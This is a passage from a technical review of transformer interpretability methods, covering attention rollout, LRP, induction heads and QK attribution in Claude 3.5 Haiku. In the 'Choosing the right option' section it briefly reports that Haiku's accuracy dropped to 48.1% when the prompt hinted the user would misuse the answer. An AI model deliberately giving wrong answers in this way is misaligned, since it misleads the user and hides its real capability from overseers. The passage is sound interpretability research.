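Attention maps leave out much of a transformer's computation. The residual stream carries each token's existing vector forward, whatever the attention weights are, so a token whose attention weight on itself is 0.1 can still keep far more than a tenth of its own information.

In an extreme example from *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 4-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets unchanged, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Three of its attention maps looked meaningful. In one, for instance, the tokens attended to closing brackets. But to copy a string, each position only has to keep its own token, and the residual stream can do that without any attention. The patterns therefore give no information about how the network solved the task.

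Feed-forward blocks can also change an answer without changing the attention maps before them. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where ice bears live, and it answered "Arctic". They traced this answer to a feed-forward neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one in layer 18 that responds to texts about sweets, the model answered "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The attention maps must have been the same up to layer 17, because both changes came later. So a model can give very different answers even when the maps in most of its layers are identical, although strongly amplifying a neuron doesn't show how much it normally matters.

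### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing late attention back to the input tokens. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that one position passes to another. To allow for the residual stream, it assumes that each token keeps half of its vector and gets the other half through attention. In matrix form, this means averaging each layer's map A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rollout then multiplies the results from the first layer to the last:

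R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1), starting from R_0 = I

The matrix product adds up all the paths between two positions, with each path counting for the product of the weights along it.

In an example with two tokens and two layers, token 1's attention weights in the first layer are (0.8, 0.2) and token 2's are (0.4, 0.6). In the second layer, they are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). Averaging with the identity matrix changes the first layer's rows to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and the second layer's to (0.55, 0.45) and (0.25, 0.75). After both layers, the share of token 1's vector that comes from token 1 is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585.

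| What token 1 draws on after two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last attention map alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two maps, without the residual stream | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Attention rollout | 0.585 | 0.415 |

The last map makes token 2 look nine times as important as token 1, but rollout ranks token 1 first. Part of the difference arises because the vector at position 2 already contains information from token 1, and the rest comes from the residual stream.

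However, this ranking depends on the assumption that attention supplies exactly half of each new vector. If it supplied 80%, token 2 would come first again, with 0.534. In a real network, attention's share depends on the lengths of the vectors, and rollout doesn't measure that share.

Rollout makes several other simplifications. It normally averages the heads of a layer, even if they do different things. It leaves out the value vectors, so an attention sink counts in full even if it contributes almost nothing. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the output layer, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, it produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat". And because it multiplies and adds only non-negative numbers, it can't show that a token counted against the answer.

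Attention flow uses the same averaged weights, but treats them as the capacities of pipes. It calculates the largest amount that could flow between a late position and one input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, the flow between token 1's final position and token 1 is 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75, and the flow to token 2 is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. These don't add up to one because each maximum is calculated separately. Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

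To test both methods, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed, which is a form of leave-one-out. They also compared the methods with gradients, and repeated that comparison on 100 film-review sentences with DistilBERT. These are the average rank correlations:

| Compared with | Raw attention, first layer | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Flow |
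|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, verb model | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb model | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow match leave-one-out much better than the last layer's map does. But the first layer's map, with no tracing, does almost as well as rollout through all six layers. On DistilBERT, none of them agrees much with the gradients. This is weak evidence against them, because Neely and colleagues found that other attribution methods hardly agree with one another on DistilBERT either.

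Results on individual examples were also mixed. In a sentence about an article on large systems, the verb had to agree with "article". The model got the agreement right, but both methods put a lot of weight on "article" and "systems". A reader can't tell from this that "systems" was a distraction that didn't lead to an error. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution, because the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

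They tested only models without a mask, and warn that in models that generate text, both methods will favour the first tokens unless someone corrects for this. Under the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose there are three tokens and no head prefers the first, so each token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. Rollout from the third token still gives the first token a share of 32% after two layers and 94% after twelve.

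### Tracing relevance back from the answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score of one possible answer as the total relevance, divides it among the inputs to the last layer, and works backwards layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. Ideally, the total stays the same in every layer, which is called conservation. If a unit computes 2 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 4, LRP splits a relevance of 4 into 6 for the first input and −2 for the second. Relevance can therefore be negative, unlike an attention weight. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks.

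Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined LRP with rollout. For every attention weight, they calculate its relevance to a chosen answer and the gradient of that answer's score with respect to the weight. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. The result replaces the attention map in a rollout:

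Ā = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

The method can give different maps for the dog and the cat in the same photograph because gradients and relevance depend on the chosen answer. But it sets negative products to zero at every layer, which discards evidence against that answer.

Chefer and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the model's accuracy, starting either with the most relevant pixels or with the least relevant ones. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of objects in 4,276 other images. All scores are percentages:

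| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention map | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Rollout achieves over half of the improvement in the first column and most of it in the second. In the third row, gradients and relevance from a single layer do about as well as rollout through all of them, so tracing attention through many layers is not essential. The last column measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model recognises a boat by the water around it, for example, a faithful map should highlight the water.

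### Rules for attention itself

Standard LRP rules don't suit two of the operations in attention, the softmax and the multiplication of attention weights by values. *AttnLRP* introduced new rules for both.

For the multiplication, the new rule divides the output's relevance among the tokens in proportion to weight times value, then gives half of each token's share to the weight and half to the value. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5, so the output is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59. If the relevance is also 0.59, the first token gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.5. The second token gets most of the relevance despite its small weight, which corrects a mistake rollout would make.

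The softmax rule then passes relevance from the weights to the scores that produced them. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

In the example, the two weights have relevances of 0.045 and 0.25, and the weights could come from scores of 2.197 and 0. The first score receives a relevance of 2.197 × (0.045 − 0.9 × 0.295) = −0.484, and the second receives 0. The first is negative because raising that score would take weight away from the token that contributes more. The relevances of the scores therefore don't add up to 0.295, the total for the weights. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a constant term, on the grounds that a softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero.

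The rule is also awkward because how it divides relevance between the two scores depends partly on something that has no effect on the output. Subtracting 2.197 from both scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, but it moves the −0.484 from the first score to the second.

In the feed-forward blocks, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through each function that acts on one number at a time, and divides it among the inputs wherever the network adds several numbers. Achtibat and colleagues found the neuron for cold places this way. A full explanation takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, however long the text is.

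They evaluated it by removing tokens in both orders, as Chefer and colleagues did, and measuring the area between the two curves. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
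| Older LRP method | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On LLaMa 2, rollout did worse than a random ranking. Removing the tokens it ranked lowest hurt the prediction more than removing the ones it ranked highest. LLaMa 2 generates text and uses a mask, so the pull towards the first tokens probably explains part of this. The second row is a later version of Chefer and colleagues' method that omits the relevance scores. Achtibat and colleagues excluded the original because it was numerically unstable in preliminary tests. They did not test raw attention, so these results don't show how much AttnLRP improves on a plain attention map.

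AttnLRP's large lead on images has little to do with its new rules for attention. For vision transformers, it also uses an existing rule that reduces noise in ordinary linear layers. When Achtibat and colleagues added the same rule to the older LRP method, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules matter more in the language models. In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, the token that AttnLRP ranked highest was part of the annotated answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the older method and 5% for rollout. (The annotations show where a person would look, so this is again a test of plausibility.)

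More recent methods extend this approach or return to attention maps. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers overlook the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position, and therefore violate conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software builds to calculate gradients, so LRP doesn't need a separate implementation for every architecture.

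Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (*There is More to Attention*, 2025) instead try to improve rollout by filtering it. They run a separate rollout for each head number, multiplying together the attention weights of the first head in every layer, then those of the second head, and so on. In each result, they keep only values well above the average. A second version also multiplies the attention weights by gradients for the chosen answer.

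Ayyar and colleagues tested both versions on photographs of Mexican buildings. In a deletion test where lower is better, filtering improved rollout from 0.345 to 0.323. The version with gradients scored 0.282, against 0.315 for AttnLRP. These differences are small compared with the scores' spreads of about 0.15 to 0.19. The filtered maps also correlated better with where people had looked in the photographs, at 0.450 against 0.410 for plain rollout. The researchers count this as a merit in itself because they want maps that are plausible as well as faithful.

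Their method has a flaw that plain rollout avoids. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one layer has no special connection to the third head in the next. Renumbering the heads in one layer wouldn't change the model's answers, but it could change the map.

### Nearly random attention on a solved task

Wen and colleagues studied whether the attention map of a single layer can at least reveal the general method a network uses to solve a task. They used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets. The string "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not. A conventional program handles such strings with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on a pile and removes it when its closing bracket arrives, so the bracket on top is always the next one to close. A transformer that copied this method would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier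 researchers had found attention heads that do.

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task in many other ways. They assumed that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Under some technical conditions, the second layer's attention then has to meet only one requirement, which they call balance. Balance means that a matched pair of brackets must cancel out, because the pair doesn't affect what can come next.

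Even uniform attention can meet this requirement. Suppose every opening bracket contributes a vector and the matching closing bracket contributes its negative. In the string "[()", the two round brackets cancel, leaving only the square bracket's vector. The feed-forward block can use this vector to determine that the next closing bracket has to be "]". The attention map is the same for every string of the same length, so it contains no information about nesting. The model tracks nesting entirely through the values and the feed-forward block.

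To see what ordinary training produces, researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting a closing bracket, but their attention maps mostly didn't look like a stack. The maps also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On one test string, the squared differences between the weights in two maps added up to 2.20 on average over 40 runs, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. Restricting the first layer to one fixed encoding of bracket type and depth reduced this to 0.24, so the variation depends a lot on the model's design.

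The networks had not learned a fully general method either, since they did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones. Accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues added a training term that encouraged balance. Balance therefore predicted performance on longer strings better than a stack-like appearance did.

These results mean that we can't conclude from a messy attention map that a language model has no orderly method, or from a tidy one that it uses the method the map suggests. But they don't show that attention in language models is nearly random. The networks were tiny and were trained on a single artificial task, whereas BERT has heads that find the verb of a direct object far more often than simple baselines do. Different maps from different networks can also all be faithful, as with Wiegreffe and Pinter's second models. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't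 conflict with studies of circuits, which examine how several parts of one model work together.

### Why one score per token fits badly

Rollout, LRP and most other heatmap methods produce one score per token. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers are badly suited to the natural reading of these scores as amounts that add up to the output. On that reading, removing a token with a score of 2 should lower the output by 2.

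In an additive model, every word has a fixed weight, and the output is the sum of the weights plus a constant. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "perfect perfect" should score 1.5 more than "perfect". A transformer's attention weights always add up to one, so each head computes an average instead of a sum. When all the tokens are identical, their value vectors are identical, so the average is the same for one copy as for fifty. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output doesn't depend on the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues conclude that a transformer cannot represent any additive model except trivial ones whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

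The proof leaves out positional encodings, which real transformers have. With them, a network could in theory tell one copy from fifty, but Leemann and colleagues argue that recovering the sum from the average would be too hard for a network of reasonable size. The proof also assumes that the text has no start marker. Wen and colleagues say their network with uniform attention needs one to tell a string from the same string repeated. The marker's share of attention shrinks as the text gets longer, so the network can use it to estimate the number of tokens. The claim that a transformer cannot tell one copy from fifty is therefore too strong for many real ones.

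The experiments suggest that transformers nevertheless fail to learn additive models in practice. Leemann and colleagues created texts from ten words with known weights and used them to train BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with positional encodings. When the texts contained only repetitions of "perfect", the transformers' outputs were almost constant, while simple fully connected networks learned roughly the right sums. SHAP, which averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens, should have given each "perfect" a score of 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, its scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The transformers had learned the wrong rule, so SHAP could have described them accurately and still not given the correct scores.

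Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM, which describes each token with two numbers. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines how much it counts beside other tokens. The output is the average of the values, weighted by a softmax of the importances. Suppose one word has v = 2 and s = 0, and another has v = −1 and s = 1.1. Together, they get weights of about 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is about −0.25. Adding the two values would give 1, and therefore the opposite classification. In one film review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweigh it.

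They then removed up to ten random tokens from real texts and used each method's scores to predict how the model's output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of AttnLRP, the next best method. But when they tested only how well the methods ranked tokens, SLALOM tied with SHAP on film reviews, and AttnLRP was close behind. Additive scores can therefore be adequate for finding the most influential tokens in a text, even when they are poor at predicting how much each one matters.

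SLALOM gives a word the same two numbers wherever it appears in a text, and it doesn't capture the meaning of phrases. It can only score "not bad" somewhere between its values for "not" and "bad", so if both words are negative alone, it scores the phrase as negative too.

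## Explaining why a head attends where it does

The strongest current argument for the interpretability of transformers is that their computation splits into parts that researchers can trace one at a time, including the part that sets the attention weights. Attention maps are then among the things to be explained, and the argument doesn't depend on them to explain outputs.

### Splitting a small transformer into paths

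Elhage and colleagues developed this approach on language models with attention layers but no feed-forward blocks. Vaswani and colleagues described a layer as joining the results of all its heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. We get the same output if we cut that matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add up the products. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own term to the output.

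The residual stream keeps these terms separate because layers only add to it. ResNets also add each block's output to a running sum, but Elhage and colleagues point out that they apply a nonlinear function to the sum or to whatever a block reads from it. (Transformers do rescale the vector before each layer, a step that the paper leaves out for simplicity.)

For a model with a single attention layer, we can write out the whole computation. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token into its first vector, and W_U the matrix that turns the last vector into logits, the scores that a final softmax converts into probabilities for the next token. If tⱼ stands for token j, the logits after token i are

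W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E tⱼ

The first term depends only on the current token and mostly captures which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head, h. The head's QK circuit gives a score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and its OV circuit gives the effect of the earlier token on each possible next token. Both are tables one can calculate from the weights without running the model.

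The tables can predict a head's mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit only relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit only relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay". So the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the tables.

They consider the method of such a small model fully known, just as a regression model can be known from its coefficients. But nobody could keep it all in mind, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table of one head has 2.5 billion entries. The QK table also contains only scores, and turning a score into an attention weight requires the scores of all the other tokens in the text.

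### Induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, one head can help determine where another attends. The main example is a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences, so that after A B … A, the model predicts B.

In the text "Aunt Sally … Aunt", a first-layer head at "Sally" attends to the token before it and adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the vector at "Sally". A second-layer head computes its key for "Sally" from that vector. At the second "Aunt", the second-layer head's query matches keys that contain "the previous token was Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally". Its OV circuit then copies "Sally", which raises that word's logit. The second-layer head is called an induction head, and the dependence of its keys on the first head is called K-composition.

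Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow which would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When there was no earlier occurrence, they attended to the start marker and did nothing, as we would expect from attention sinks. The weights also fitted the account, since a summary statistic showed that all the induction heads have QK circuits that match a token with itself and OV circuits that raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to.

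The induction head's attention map correctly shows where the predicted word comes from. The first head determines where the induction head attends, but its map looks trivial because it shows only that every token attends to its neighbour. A gradient could also fail to reveal this dependence. If the induction head puts almost all its weight on "Sally", small changes to the key hardly alter that weight, so the first "Aunt" gets a low attribution score even though the mechanism depends on it.

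The two-layer model is more complicated than the paper first reported. A software bug had affected the diagram of connections between heads, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in larger models too, but their small models lack feed-forward blocks, which contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

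### Why attribution graphs held attention fixed

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward block using learned features, only a few of which are active at once. A learned feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that usually responds to one recognisable thing, such as the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then drew attribution graphs, each a diagram of the model's computation on one prompt. The nodes include the active features and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to another.

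These contributions are easy to calculate if doubling a feature doubles its effect. Attention does not work this way, because a feature can also change the attention weights. The researchers therefore recorded the attention weights on the prompt and held them fixed while calculating the edges, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. The graph could then show what the heads moved between tokens, but not why they attended to those tokens.

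*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example of what this leaves out. When a text mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the original graph, a strong edge leads from the "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. An attention map would have shown about as much. According to the paper, this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts.

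The graphs also added up the contributions of all heads, so they didn't show which heads had produced an edge. Separating the heads is hard when two features are many layers apart, because the number of routes through different heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by identifying features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. A head's share of an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

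Aₜₛ × aₛ × aₜ × (vₜᵀ W_O W_V vₛ)

Here Aₜₛ is the attention weight between the two positions, aₛ and aₜ are the features' activations, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. Unlike an attention map, this product reflects both what information the head carries and whether that information points in a direction that matters for the target.

The drawback is that the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear in these graphs, so a graph may describe only the prompt it was made for. An edge can also involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces that number by retraining the model itself. Accounting for 90% of an edge took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads in its sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2.

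### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

To explain the weights themselves, Kamath and colleagues start from the attention score before the softmax. It equals x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where x_q is the residual stream at the receiving token, x_k is the residual stream at the token it may attend to, and W_QK is the product W_QᵀW_K. They rewrite both vectors as sums of learned features with the help of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce a vector from a few active features. If x_q = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and x_k = Σⱼ bⱼgⱼ, with activations a and b and directions f and g, then

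x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)

QK attribution writes the attention score as a sum with a term for each pair of features, one at the query and one at the key. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. The sum also includes terms for a constant part of each vector and for the error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found two reasons why the important heads attend to "Sally". The heads attend to names in general, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, they scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads compute their keys. The information that these heads could copy from "Sally" stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is much better evidence than an edge in a graph, because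 they changed the supposed reason for attending without changing the content to be copied.

The first step, which carries information from "Aunt" to "Sally", also seems to differ from the toy model's. The toy model's head attends to the previous token, while the heads involved here respond mainly to a first name at the query and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. But Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for future work, and position probably matters when a text contains several titles and names.

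Several pairs of query and key features can contribute at once. When a text mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". One pair matches "Mary" at the query with "token after Mary" at the key, and another matches features for the names of aunts and uncles at both the query and the key. The attention map shows a single number for their combined effect.

In another example, Haiku answers "grand" (large) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). The heads that turn "small" into "large" depend partly on "opposite" features at the query. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, Haiku began to predict "petit" and words with similar meanings, such as "faible" (weak).

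### Choosing the right option

Multiple-choice questions are a good test because the letter of the right answer appears in the prompt next to the wrong ones. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The original graph again showed only that information about "B" had moved from the option to the answer.

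QK attribution identified a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. In the heads that carry the letter, this feature interacts with a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacts with the constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question.

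In an invented example, the "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on option B and 0 on the other two options. The multiple-choice feature has an activation of 2, and the head's matrix gives the pair a strength of 0.5, so the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to B's score. The constant part of the query adds 1.2, which brings B's score to 4.2, while the other options score 0. If there are no other tokens to attend to, the softmax gives B 97% of the weight. Without the multiple-choice feature, B's score would be 1.2 and its weight 62%.

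Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to option A or C, only on the key side. The answer changed as they expected. This shows that the model uses the feature to select an option, but not how it knows that 1945 is correct, which is what a user asking why Haiku answered 1945 most needs to know. The graph suggests that the feature arises from a combination of "1945" and "end of World War 2" features, but error terms hide the connections between tokens.

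Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a later test of the same kind of head on 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would misuse the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was usually still more active on the right option, but other feature pairs had negative products, which lowered the scores there. Weakening a single query-side feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers changed only the queries of some middle-layer heads. Weakening the key-side feature it interacts with did not reliably restore accuracy, and error terms contributed in ways that Anthropic could not fully describe.

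The essay *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that this can't be the only mechanism by which language models answer such questions. If the options come before the question, a model that reads from left to right can't mark the correct one while reading it. The essay finds that similar heads contribute to the answer whether or not the model could mark the correct option. The experiments used Llama 3 models and considered only heads that affect the output directly, so they don't refute the result for Haiku, but they are a reason not to generalise from one prompt format to all multiple-choice questions.

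### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when "yellow" was replaced with "red". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Instead, two groups of heads compare the colour with the banana directly. When one group, the concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana", it produces a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". When the other group, the discordance heads, does so, it produces a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". The same feature pairs have opposite effects on the two groups:

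| Feature pair | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow (query) and banana (key) | raises it | lowers it |
| red (query) and banana (key) | lowers it | raises it |

The researchers kept the prompt about a yellow banana but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

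The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23", the heads match a feature for numbers that are 5 apart with the number 5. Here too, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first calculates the sum.

This case also shows why averaging attention over heads can be misleading. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" both before and after the intervention. If the concordance heads lose about as much weight as the discordance heads gain, the averaged map stays nearly the same while the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

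### What QK attribution leaves unexplained

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the invented example, if option C also had a score of 4.2, option B's weight would fall from 97% to just under 50%, even though B's feature pairs would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs for every token, including those that lower a score, but someone still has to search through them by hand to learn why a head did not attend elsewhere.

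Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in *HeadVis*. Their analysis considers one pair of tokens at a time, so it would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". A head could follow this rule just by giving A a higher score than B. The head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe or else to the start marker appears to follow such a rule.

Error terms are a second problem, and they matter most where an explanation is most needed, as with the source of the "correct answer" feature. Feature names are also human interpretations. An intervention can confirm that a direction in the model's activity affects the answer, but not that "correct answer" is the best description of it.

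Interventions are hard to interpret because other heads can compensate. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many changes to produce the same effect. So if researchers change only one head and the model's answer stays the same, they can't conclude that the head was unimportant.

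Finally, each explanation covers only the prompt on which the researchers calculated it. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attributions for individual years did not show that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. The researchers discovered this by trying different years. They also found that the head that selects multiple-choice answers seems to do something more general in ordinary text.

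### Newer ways of explaining attention scores

Research in 2026 has extended QK attribution and developed alternatives to it. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The strongest feature pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, just as an ordinary induction head would. It follows the pattern A B … A, with a rhyme in place of a repeated word. The attention map alone doesn't show what the two words have in common.

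In another text, about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head was responding to a difference between two countries, although the map seemed to show attention to the word "a".

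Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and don't reconstruct activations exactly, so some researchers look for the relevant features in the queries and keys themselves. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare cases in which a query and a key share some property with cases in which they don't. For each case, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key to get a table of products. They then average the tables in each group and subtract one average from the other. This cancels whatever the two groups have in common, and the main directions in the remaining table show how the head represents the property.

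They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B with prompts that place nine things in nine boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. The model can find the right box by its position in the list or by the word "jam". Position usually took up two or three dimensions of the queries and keys, and the identity of the word took up nine or ten. When they swapped one of these components between the keys of the right box and another box, some of the attention moved to the other box. When they swapped both, most of the attention moved. Swapping random components of the same size had a negligible effect.

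The method also divides each attention score into a part due to position, a part due to the word and an unexplained remainder, so it shows how much of the score it explains, unlike a list of the strongest feature pairs. Its main limitation is that researchers have to know which properties to look for. In a second experiment, on heads that pick out items of a requested category, exchanging the category components moved only part of the attention, so those heads must also use other information.

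*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also looks for small sets of dimensions that cause a head to attend to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* builds on this idea to trace a circuit from a single run of the model, without training a replacement for any part of it. Like QK attribution, however, it explains only one prompt at a time.

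### Tracing attention in images

These methods are harder to apply to vision transformers because an image has so many tokens. An image divided into 14 × 14 patches has 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of patches in every head, and the methods then split each pair's score into pairs of features. An image patch is also harder to label than a word.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore leaves attention out. It identifies features in the residual stream at each layer, averages their activity over all patches, and estimates how much each feature affects those in the next layer. The resulting circuits reproduced much of the models' behaviour. On a scale where 100% means a circuit fully accounts for the score of the chosen class, they averaged 94.1% across circuit sizes for a standard vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Random sets of features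 reached about 30%. Because the method averages over patches, its circuits can't show which patches exchanged information, or why.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons, for instance how it gets from features for fire and a face to "angry". Adding strong noise to features that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct label about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. The fire feature therefore helps produce the answer "angry". But because the circuit also averages over patches, it doesn't show why any head attends to the flames.

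Work on models that combine images and text has so far used the older method, which holds attention patterns fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws attribution graphs this way for Gemma-3-4b-it, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. Both can therefore run into the "Aunt Sally" problem, where the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended there.

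Lee and colleagues cite two studies that split the query-key products of vision transformers into components for position and content, and a third on how these models link patches of the same object. To explain a particular classification as Kamath and colleagues explained "Yes" and "No", researchers would still have to connect such components to the features that produce the answer, and then change them to see whether the answer changes.

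## Whether an attention head has one describable function

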